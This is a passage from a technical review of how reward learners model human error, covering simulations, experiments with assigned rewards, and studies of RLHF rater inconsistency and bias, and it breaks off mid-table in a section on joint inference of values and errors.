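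Noise can help too, since how often someone makes mistakes shows how far apart the options are in value. Chan and colleagues prove that, for some choices between two options, a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify the reward function completely, while a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals nothing about it.

Chan and colleagues tested the idea more widely in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. A rational planner adds the immediate reward of each action to the discounted value of where it leads, then takes the action with the highest total. They changed one part of this calculation at a time, for example by exaggerating the chance of good outcomes, counting only the best moment, or looking only a few steps ahead. Every bias except one modelled on prospect theory had at least one strength at which 30 steps by the biased planner were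 more informative than 30 steps by a rational planner.

The same biases made behaviour less informative at many other strengths, and the simulations always gave the learner the exact type and strength of the bias. Behaviour that helps the learner may be bad for the person, as when a driver leaves the road. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but did not try this with people.

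### How much a wrong error model costs

In the same simulations, a learner that wrongly assumed a biased person was Boltzmann-rational could reach conclusions worse than its starting guess. For example, a short-sighted person on a gridworld may walk to a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the small reward were worth nearly as much as the large one, so the learner overrates the small reward.

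Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With four candidates, a learner with no information assigns the true one a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.4. If it puts nearly all the probability on a wrong candidate and leaves 1% for the true one, the loss rises to 4.6. The damage looks smaller when we measure the reward earned by acting on what the learner inferred. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality still earned about 80% of the possible reward, because finding the best place on a map doesn't require an accurate value for every other place. A robot that has to collect one prize can succeed despite errors that would mislead a system trading off several of a person's values.

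In many of the tests by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting, when the person was really planning only a few steps ahead, also did better than the Boltzmann learner. These gains from approximate models are encouraging because an adaptive experiment might identify someone's type of bias well before it could measure the bias precisely.

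Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the error model has to be. They first proved that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, there is always some possible person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the learner expects but whose reward function is far from the one it infers. Such a person is unlikely to arise by chance, because the proof has to alter the choice probabilities at precisely the actions that the learner happened to observe.

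Their optimistic result excludes people like this. It requires, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition, they prove that:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

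The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the assumed reward moves away from its best-fitting value, so the guarantee is useful only if behaviour responds clearly to the reward. Suppose the unknown reward is the position of a landing pad across a screen, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model error is 0.01. If c is 2, the squared error is at most 0.01, so the learner typically places the pad within about a tenth of the screen's width of its true position. If c is 0.02, the limit on the squared error is 1, which allows the pad to be anywhere on the screen.

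Hong and colleagues also prove that a wrong discount factor causes an error no larger than a fixed multiple of the mismatch. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's worst-case result, in which a mismatch of any size can be disastrous, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The traveller example allowed implausibly large rewards, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and in their simulations only one number was unknown, such as the value of reaching a goal. A developer who knows that much about a task can tolerate a rougher error model.

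Hong and colleagues' simulations agreed with the optimistic result. Simulated people who were short-sighted, or who misjudged the effects of their actions, caused small errors in the inferred reward when their behaviour was close to the model's predictions. The researchers then collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one model to imitate all ten players, treated it as the true human, and gave the learner increasingly accurate approximations to it. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. This test used human errors, but it averaged ten people into one model and again gave the learner only one number to infer.

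A wrong rationality coefficient is a milder mistake because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the person's behaviour then falls short of what the learner expects by an amount at most proportional to the square of the mismatch.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who are still learning by stopping a player's training early, and found that the inferred reward improved as the player did. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove how much an observer can learn from watching such people. For example, someone might try several kinds of film and settle on thrillers. If the observer knows only that this person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out that thrillers are the favourite, but it can't reliably work out how much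 the person prefers them to comedies, because the person may stop choosing comedies altogether. If the person instead remains Boltzmann-rational while their estimates approach the true values, the frequencies of their choices eventually reveal the differences in value between all the options.

### Whether people fit the simulations

A simulation can show that a method works when its assumptions hold and how badly it fails when one is wrong, but not that people satisfy those assumptions, because the researchers decide how the simulated people behave. For example, Shah and colleagues gave each simulated person one way of planning across thousands of maps, and the simulated drivers in Banerjee and colleagues' study never shifted their attention during a trip. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their simulated users with confirmation bias, noting that real choices may also reflect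 habit, strategy, changing goals or a bias that varies over time.

Studies of real people have the opposite limitation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards and planning depth together from 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a busy road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Their model gives everyone in a task the same reward function but lets the number of steps they look ahead change with the situation. On road layouts and traffic scenarios held out of training, it predicted 65% of the pedestrian moves and 72% of the driving moves, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard learner that assumed unlimited foresight.

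The inferred planning depth also correlated with people's answers to questionnaires about anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some independent evidence that it measures something real. The inferred rewards have no such check. Kim and colleagues had no hidden reward function to compare them with, and in the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the learner that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the reward. The pedestrian game gave points for finishing early and deducted them for collisions, but we can't tell from those rules whether someone who waited at the kerb had misjudged a gap in the traffic or disliked taking the risk.

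## Studies of people teaching reward learners

Experimenters can also assign a reward function to real people. They tell participants how many points or dollars each outcome is worth and ask them to give feedback as though they wanted those points or dollars. The feedback contains real human mistakes, which simulations can't provide, but the experimenters still know which reward function the learner should recover.

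### How reliable each kind of feedback is

Most reward learners assume the same rationality coefficient, beta, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether fitting beta separately for each kind helps. They collected feedback about a known reward function and found the beta that made this feedback most probable. The learner then used that beta to interpret the same person's feedback about unknown rewards.

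Seven people steered a circle across a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own score and reaching the far corner earned 250 points. The researchers made demonstrations hard to give by having the circle move six times a second and keep sliding in the same direction if nobody pressed a key. Comparisons between two finished routes were easy because people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, divided equally among five reward functions. To test each reward function, the researchers fitted beta on the other four.

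With demonstrations, the fitted beta led to better results than a beta of 1, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. With comparisons, the fitted beta made no detectable difference, because people answered them almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study produced 35 results for each method, five from each person, so the results are not independent and the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

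The learner chose which kind of feedback to request by expected information gain, which also depends on beta. In simulations where people were equally reliable at every kind of feedback, demonstrations were more informative at high values of beta and comparisons at low ones. A demonstrator can take many routes, and a careless one often takes a route that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner can leave those routes out and offer only two informative ones. A learner that overestimates how well people demonstrate may therefore request the wrong kind of feedback and then give it too much weight.

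When the right beta is unknown, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. Suppose a learner is choosing between two equally likely reward functions. Under the true one, the first option in every question is better by 1 point, and under the false one, the second option is better by 1 point. A careless person whose beta is 0.2 picks the better option 55% of the time, so in five questions they make more mistakes than correct choices about 41% of the time. If they make exactly three mistakes, a learner that assumes a beta of 5 assigns the false reward function a probability of 99%, while one that assumes 0.2 assigns it 55%.

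Underestimating a person's rationality does less harm than overestimating it. If the person never makes a mistake and the learner assumes a beta of 0.2, five correct answers raise the learner's probability for the true reward function to 73%. That is too low, but the true function is already the most probable, and more questions will raise its probability further.

Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When someone makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed beta rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever beta the learner assumes. In their simulations, underestimating beta left the inferred scores further from the true ones, although the behaviour based on them was about as good.

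### Reward collected or decisions made

Beta describes how reliably people pick the better option, but they may not mean by "better" what the learner assumes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, such as three moves by a delivery van. Most reward learners assume that people compare the reward collected during each stretch. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions, which they measure by regret:

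Regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected + best total still available at the end)

Both accounts use the Boltzmann-rational formula, one with the difference in reward collected and the other with the difference in regret.

For example, a van is six moves from a destination worth $50, and each move costs $1, so the best possible total is $44. In one stretch, the van makes three moves towards the destination. In the other, it makes three moves away and picks up a $1 coin on the last.

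| | Towards the destination | Towards the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −3 | −2 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 9 = 41 |
| Regret | 44 − 44 = 0 | 44 − 39 = 5 |

With beta at 1, the reward-collected account predicts that people will prefer the coin route 73% of the time, while the regret account predicts that they will prefer the other route 99% of the time. If people judge decisions, a learner that assumes they are adding up rewards will misread them, and might conclude that they dislike coins or enjoy the squares on the way to the destination.

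Knox and colleagues taught online participants to drive a van around a simulated town, where hitting a sheep cost $50. They excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a stretch of driving in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences between stretches. Regret predicted these preferences better than reward collected did, but neither predicted them well. The model based on regret typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 57%, and the model based on reward collected gave it 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

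The researchers then hid the reward function and tried to recover it from the preferences. With samples of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret learner found a nearly optimal way to drive more often than the other learner. With about 180 or more, both learners always found one.

The second result depended on extra comparisons that Knox and colleagues had collected only to help the reward-collected learner. Without them, that learner drove worse than a van moving at random, because adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference in total reward between two stretches of equal length. A cost of $1 per move and a gain of $1 per move predict the same preferences, but a van that pays for each move heads for the destination, while one that earns money from each move keeps driving forever. The extra comparisons included stretches of different lengths, since some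 ended early. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to identify the best behaviour without these extra comparisons.

The regret account assumes that people can recognise a good decision. It did well even though the researchers made the town complicated enough that participants often couldn't work out the best route, but it may do worse in tasks that people understand less. The distinction matters mainly for behaviour with several steps, and largely disappears when raters compare single answers from a language model.

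### Changing people to fit the model

A developer could also keep the learner's error model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery van in three ways:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed the reward collected or the regret for each stretch. This requires knowing the reward function already, so it was only a test of whether people can be influenced.
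- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised using it with corrections, and then judged new pairs by it.
- **Changing the question.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers compared each group with a control group. The last column of the table comes from their reading of performance curves, without a statistical test.

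| Change | Target account | People changed / control | Answers fitted the target better | Learner did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Reward collected | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Reward collected | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | Reward collected | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
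| Training, then a different task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Reward collected | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not detectably | Yes |

Training people to judge by the reward collected made their answers fit that account, but the learner did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem with constant rewards described above. People's answers can therefore fit an error model and still leave the learner with a poor reward function.

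The effect of a question can also be hard to predict. In a version of the town with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the money collected and where the van ended up. The only detectable shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

The training and question experiments were small, and the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who had learned about regret. Exclusions this uneven may have left different kinds of people in each group, even though assignment was random.

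Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. That is plausible in this task because everyone had learned the same dollar values, and "Which path do you prefer?" can reasonably mean either of two things. A question with only one reasonable meaning reduces error because it is clear what the answer refers to.

But training also led people to apply a rule they only partly accepted. When asked afterwards how often they had agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), people taught to judge by reward collected averaged 4.2, and those taught to judge by regret averaged 6.3. The disagreement did little harm when researchers assigned the reward. If people had been judging by their own values, it might have been the only sign that the rule left out something they cared about.

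If a developer trains raters to ignore the length of an answer, the training corrects a rater who mistook length for quality, but it also overrides the preference of one who wants thorough answers. Afterwards, the learner can't distinguish the two raters. The developer has made a normative assumption in the instructions, where other researchers might notice it less easily than in the error model.

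One way to limit this problem is to ask more than one kind of question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of preferences under different accounts, such as judging by outcomes and judging by decisions. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Both kinds of answer together give a learner more information than either kind alone.

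### When a false belief looks like a preference

In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting beta helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they misjudged the chances of good and bad outcomes. People who misjudge those chances may still choose sensibly given what they believe, so treating their choices as noisier doesn't reveal what they want.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to test how much beliefs affect feedback. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie without falling into any holes. Some were told that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, and others that the ground was slippery and the elf could slide into a hole. The goal was the same for everyone.

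Participants gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles to make the elf stop and replan. They never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't learn from the results. The researchers measured whether each person's feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground.

The warning about slippery ground moved feedback towards the more cautious routes by about one standard deviation, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. Shaheen and colleagues also asked people how likely they thought the elf was to slip. They estimate that these beliefs accounted for just over half of the effect with the grassy pictures and about a third with the icy ones. They detected no difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

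The rest of the effect must have had another cause. One set of instructions began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which may have changed how cautious people were regardless of what they believed about the ground. The split between beliefs and other causes is also less certain than the total effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the beliefs.

The trial did not train a reward learner on the feedback it measured, but we can work out what a standard one would infer. Suppose the ground is stable, each step loses 1 point, and the elf can take 11 steps along an edge or 15 steps around it. Someone who wrongly believes that the edge is slippery picks the longer route 88% of the time. With beta at 1, that rate implies that the longer route is better by 2 points. The longer route loses 4 more points in steps, so the learner would infer a penalty of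 6 points for walking along the edge. The person doesn't mind edges and only wants to avoid falling. A robot trained on this reward function would take the longer route even where nobody could slip.

As in the simulations by Hong and colleagues, the size of the mistake depends on how much the belief changes what people do.

An experimenter could correct the belief and see whether the person's choice changes, as with Alice and the doughnut shop. Shaheen and colleagues asked how likely a slip was, which provides evidence that is missing from the choice of route. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a way to infer such beliefs from behaviour. In its simulations, the method worked best when a person misunderstood the controls in the same way everywhere. Inferring beliefs and rewards together requires further assumptions (see the section on theory).

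Letting people watch the results may not correct a false belief. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person might always stop the elf before it reaches the edge and so never see that the edge is safe.

### What an assigned reward leaves untested

Only one of these four studies, by Ghosal and colleagues, chose feedback adaptively, and its learner selected from recorded answers after participants had given all their demonstrations and then all their comparisons. Knox and colleagues did not adapt their comparisons to each person's earlier answers. In their main training and question experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fixed 500 pairs in advance so that every group would judge the same ones. Shaheen and colleagues designed their maps so that the best routes for stable and slippery ground would be far apart, which helps distinguish the two beliefs, but everyone saw the same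 maps regardless of their answers. None of the studies tested a reward learner that questions someone live and uses each answer to choose the next question.

An experimenter who assigns the reward also decides what counts as a mistake. Suppose a participant in the delivery task hates the idea of hitting a sheep and takes long detours to avoid sheep. The analysis would count those detours as errors because the assigned cost of a collision is $50, even if the participant's own values would justify them. Participants also had little reason to adopt the assigned values, because Ghosal, Hatgis-Kessell, Shaheen and their colleagues paid them for their time or gave them course credit, regardless of how many points the route was worth.

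Participants can read the score for each colour off the screen, so the fitted beta measures how reliably people apply scores they are given. People judging by their own values have a harder task. Someone choosing a flat, for example, has to work out how much quiet matters compared with light, and may be undecided or change their mind. People may be more or less reliable when they have to work out the scores for themselves.

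Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on getting a person to adopt a known reward function, which may be hard outside a game. They suggest that a learner could instead fit beta while the reward is still unknown, by averaging over the possible reward functions. This would work in their grid because they fixed the overall size of the rewards in advance, as Virk and colleagues did.

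## Evidence from the ratings used to train language models

People who rate a language model's answers for RLHF judge by their own values, so a developer has no known reward function to check their ratings against. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), researchers can usually see the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, often with a time and sometimes with a code for the rater. They can rarely see how long the rater had been working, what the rater had just read or when the rater last took a break.

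Raters seldom judge the same answer twice. If four out of five raters prefer answer A, the fifth may have made a careless error, misread the question or wanted something different. One choice from each person is not enough to tell which. Developers commonly train on the majority's choice and discard contested questions or give them less weight.

### From no opinion to a settled preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research by Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political questions months apart, which suggested that they had no opinion but answered anyway. Slovic and other psychologists later showed that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever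 considerations come to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore place ratings on a spectrum from no opinion to a settled preference, with a separate category for failures of the rating task. They illustrate this classification with PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for language models' replies. The table shows how they classified 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same reply.

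| Kind of rating | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
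| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

To tell these apart, they propose that a developer repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. Ratings that change over time suggest that the rater has no opinion, and ratings that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of these checks would reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "comforting", because each rater could be perfectly consistent.

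The 44 cases are weaker evidence than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the counts don't measure how often people repeat their scores. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used generic content as one sign of a non-attitude.

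A person might also use the scale differently at different times. One rater gave the same polite acknowledgement 50 on one occasion and 100 on another. The 50 could have meant "nothing special" and the 100 "nothing wrong with it". That rater might still reliably pick the better of two replies, which is the usual task in RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers reflect stable preferences.

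The estimates of how common inconsistency is in PRISM are hard to interpret. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings had clearly different scores, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs did. More than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis involved different replies to nearly the same prompt, and a rater can reasonably score different replies differently.

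### When the wording changes

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains harm scores from 0 to 100 that 100 people gave to requests someone might make of an AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for the wording. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

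In two of the pairs, similar shares of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average score moved much in only one. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed by that much, yet the averages were 48 and 49 because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, as noise would. In the reactor pair, 24% did, and the averages were 80 and 65, a gap that asking more people would not remove.

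If the two reactor requests are equivalent, the gap is a bias caused by wording. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. One version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and raters may have thought the first was more dangerous. PluriHarms also contains no exact repeats, so we don't know how much a rater's scores would have changed if the wording had stayed the same.

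### What removing inconsistent raters removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a person's scores varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. A ratio near 0 means the person gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. A ratio of 1 means their scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests.

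The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. To see whether this would affect decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded whether most of the panel rated each request harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

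In the detailed results, the researchers list 17 changed verdicts when panels came only from the consistent half of the raters and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half, but do not show how these counts produce 18.6%. If 18.6% combines the two counts, keeping only the consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. The researchers also did not report results for panels drawn from a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

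A more basic problem is that someone can have a high ratio without changing their mind. Suppose two people each score 50 harmless requests and 50 about weapons. The strict rater gives 90 to every request about weapons and 0 to the rest. The lenient rater gives 90 to the ten worst requests about weapons and 0 to the rest. Each would give every request the same score again next month. But the strict rater has a ratio of 0 and an average score of 45, while the lenient rater has a ratio of about 1.8 and an average score of 9.

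A real disagreement about what counts as harmful could therefore produce the link that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and leniency. Filtering would then remove people with a lenient view, and the verdicts would change because the remaining raters were stricter.

Difficult questions can also make careful people look inconsistent. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, while differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation, so filtering would probably not exclude a particular demographic group, though it could exclude a point of view.

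Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Another option is to keep the dissenting raters and model each person separately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

### Raters under strain

The same person may judge differently when tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could make raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical advice. Their paper sets out this hypothesis and a plan for auditing it.

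They use a simple calculation to show how a small shift could matter. Suppose rested raters choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, raters under strain choose it 65% of the time, and 20% of ratings come from raters under strain. The overall rate is then 53%, and a reward learner with beta set to 1 would score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher than the other.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge this advantage. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by e^(a/β), where a is the comforting answer's advantage and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

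The judgements of raters who share an employer and a schedule may also shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a within-group correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimated preference less certain but doesn't change the average shift.

All these figures are illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain, low pay and heavy workloads among content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found much less direct evidence about the people who compare answers for RLHF, and they don't claim that strain has changed these raters' choices. Nobody has directly measured how strongly the raters' judgements are correlated, and the size of any shift is unknown.

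The paper's five predictions are also untested. One is that raters increasingly prefer comforting answers as they see more distressing content, which only someone with a company's private records could check. The authors have planned a pilot study of three versions of one public language model, taken from successive stages of its training. It will test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable and can detect differences between the versions. It can't show that raters' working conditions caused any differences, because the training data and methods also changed between stages.

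Even if researchers proved that strain changes ratings, they would still have to decide whether it makes the ratings better or worse. A distressed rater may overvalue comfort, or may understand better than a rested rater what a distressed user needs.

### Weighting each choice by how rational it looks

To decide which choices should get a lower beta, Horter and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. It decides which of the two answers is more biased. For their larger dataset, it did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers combined the results into a score, D, for the answer that the rater chose. They then set beta for that choice:

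beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the score D at which beta falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With the settings for the larger dataset (k = 30 and θ = 0.4), beta is above 0.99 when D is 0.2 and below 0.01 when D is 0.6. The formula therefore gives nearly full weight to choices with scores well below θ and nearly discards those with scores well above it.

The score applies to the chosen answer because some people choose well even on questions that mislead most others. When Horter and colleagues based beta on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

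The experiments used simulated raters instead of people. The researchers took test questions designed to provoke cognitive biases and paired the correct or least biased answer to each with a biased one. The simulated raters usually preferred the biased answer. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, then used it to train a small language model. The larger dataset covered 29 biases, and the table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on 2,900 new questions from that dataset.

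| Biased choices for each correct choice | Correct answers with beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers with beta adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The model answered 42% of these questions correctly before any of this training. On a separate test of truthfulness, the adjusted version did about as well as the original model.

Most of this improvement must come from the judge. When three out of four choices favour the wrong answer, a model trained on the choices alone learns that answer. The model learns the right one because the judge gives the three biased choices almost no weight and leaves the correct one at full weight.

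If the judge has the same bias as the raters, it will label the correct answer as the biased one, and the formula will suppress the correct choices instead. To guard against this, Horter and colleagues tested the judge for the larger dataset on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it was systematically wrong. After this correction, it identified the biased answer 82% of the time. But the correction requires examples with known right answers, which ordinary RLHF data don't include.

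The gain from adjusting beta depended heavily on how accurate the judge was for each bias. Adjusting beta raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues stress that a poor judge did not make the results worse. However, the model they compared against answered only about 2% of all the questions correctly, so the results had almost no room to get worse.

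They also added random noise to the judge's scores and recalculated beta. The adjustments still did more good than harm when the judge was right only 57% of the time. They did not retrain the model for this test, and random noise is a milder problem than a judge that makes the same mistake as the raters every time.

In ordinary use, the judge would also have to decide what counts as a bias. If a rater prefers longer answers, for example, the judge would have to decide whether that preference is a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented irrational behaviour.

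### Why records seldom reveal the cause

Rating records can show that people contradict themselves, or that ratings from one group or period lean in one direction. They seldom show why, because several explanations usually fit. The rater who scored the same reply 87 once and 54 another time may have had no opinion, thought of different considerations, been tired one of those times, or seen a much better reply just before giving the 54. They may also have changed their mind for a good reason, in which case the later score is the one to keep. Repeating and rewording questions would narrow the possibilities, but it wouldn't expose a rater who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, because that rater's answers would be consistent.

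Changes in working practices occasionally help show what influences ratings. If a company shortened its raters' shifts on a certain date and kept the prompts, models and instructions the same, a sudden change in ratings would suggest that tiredness had affected them. But companies often change several of these at once. An experimenter can isolate the effect of shift length by randomly assigning raters to short or long shifts and giving everyone the same questions.

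Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, make a broader case for studying human supervision in this way. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage of training and oversight, while the psychology of those judgements has received little attention. They identify five bottlenecks:

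- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement:** people make systematic errors, and their judgements depend on the circumstances.
- **Plural and contested values:** people want different things and disagree about what is right.
- **Limited attention and throughput:** people can examine only a small part of what AI systems produce.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning:** people struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise.
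- **Expertise-limited verification:** people can't reliably check work that is beyond their own knowledge.

Psychologists have studied biases for decades, but *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for 2026 by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. We therefore don't know how well findings about gambles and product ratings apply to a rater comparing two long answers.

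AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda proposes experiments on how to collect and use human ratings. One would test whether giving more weight to confident raters improves the trained model, and another whether raters should discuss an answer before scoring it. A third would give raters more time, which might improve each judgement but would produce fewer of them. The agenda also proposes studying whether raters with an AI assistant ignore its advice or follow it too readily. It reports no results from any of these studies.

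For these experiments, AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, such as whether a piece of code works. Experimenters can then count mistakes, as they did when participants guessed which bingo cage the balls came from. The assumption doesn't fit questions of contested values. If two raters disagree about whether a blunt answer is honest or unkind, an experiment can show what would change each rater's judgement, but not which judgement the model should learn.

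## Designs for learning values and errors together

A person's choice could come from a real preference, a length bias or tiredness. A reward learner can consider all three by treating each combination of a reward function and an error model as a candidate explanation. It gives each candidate a probability and updates all the probabilities after each answer, as adaptive experiments already do with other kinds of candidates.

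### Scoring questions about pairs

Write r for a reward function and e for an error model. After n answers, the probability of a pair is:

P(r, e | answers) ∝ P(r, e) × P(answer 1 | r, e) × … × P(answer n | r, e)

P(r, e) is the pair's probability before the learner sees any answers. The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities form the joint posterior. To find the probability of one reward function alone, the learner adds up the probabilities of all pairs that contain it.

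The learner can score a question in two ways. The joint score is the expected information gain about values and errors together, so learning about either counts equally. The reward-only score counts only information about the reward r. Ghosal and colleagues fitted beta first, then had their learner use a reward-only score to choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

In the answer-length example, suppose A is better than B by either 0.5 or 2 points, and extra length adds either 0 or 1.5 points to how strongly the rater favors an answer. We treat the four combinations as equally likely and set beta to 1. The learner can have the rater compare the original pair, in which A is longer, or rewritten versions in which the lengths are equal or A is shorter.

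| Question | Picks A: gap 0.5, no length effect | Picks A: gap 0.5, length effect 1.5 | Picks A: gap 2, no length effect | Picks A: gap 2, length effect 1.5 | Bits in total | Bits about quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A longer | 62% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 0.087 | 0.042 |
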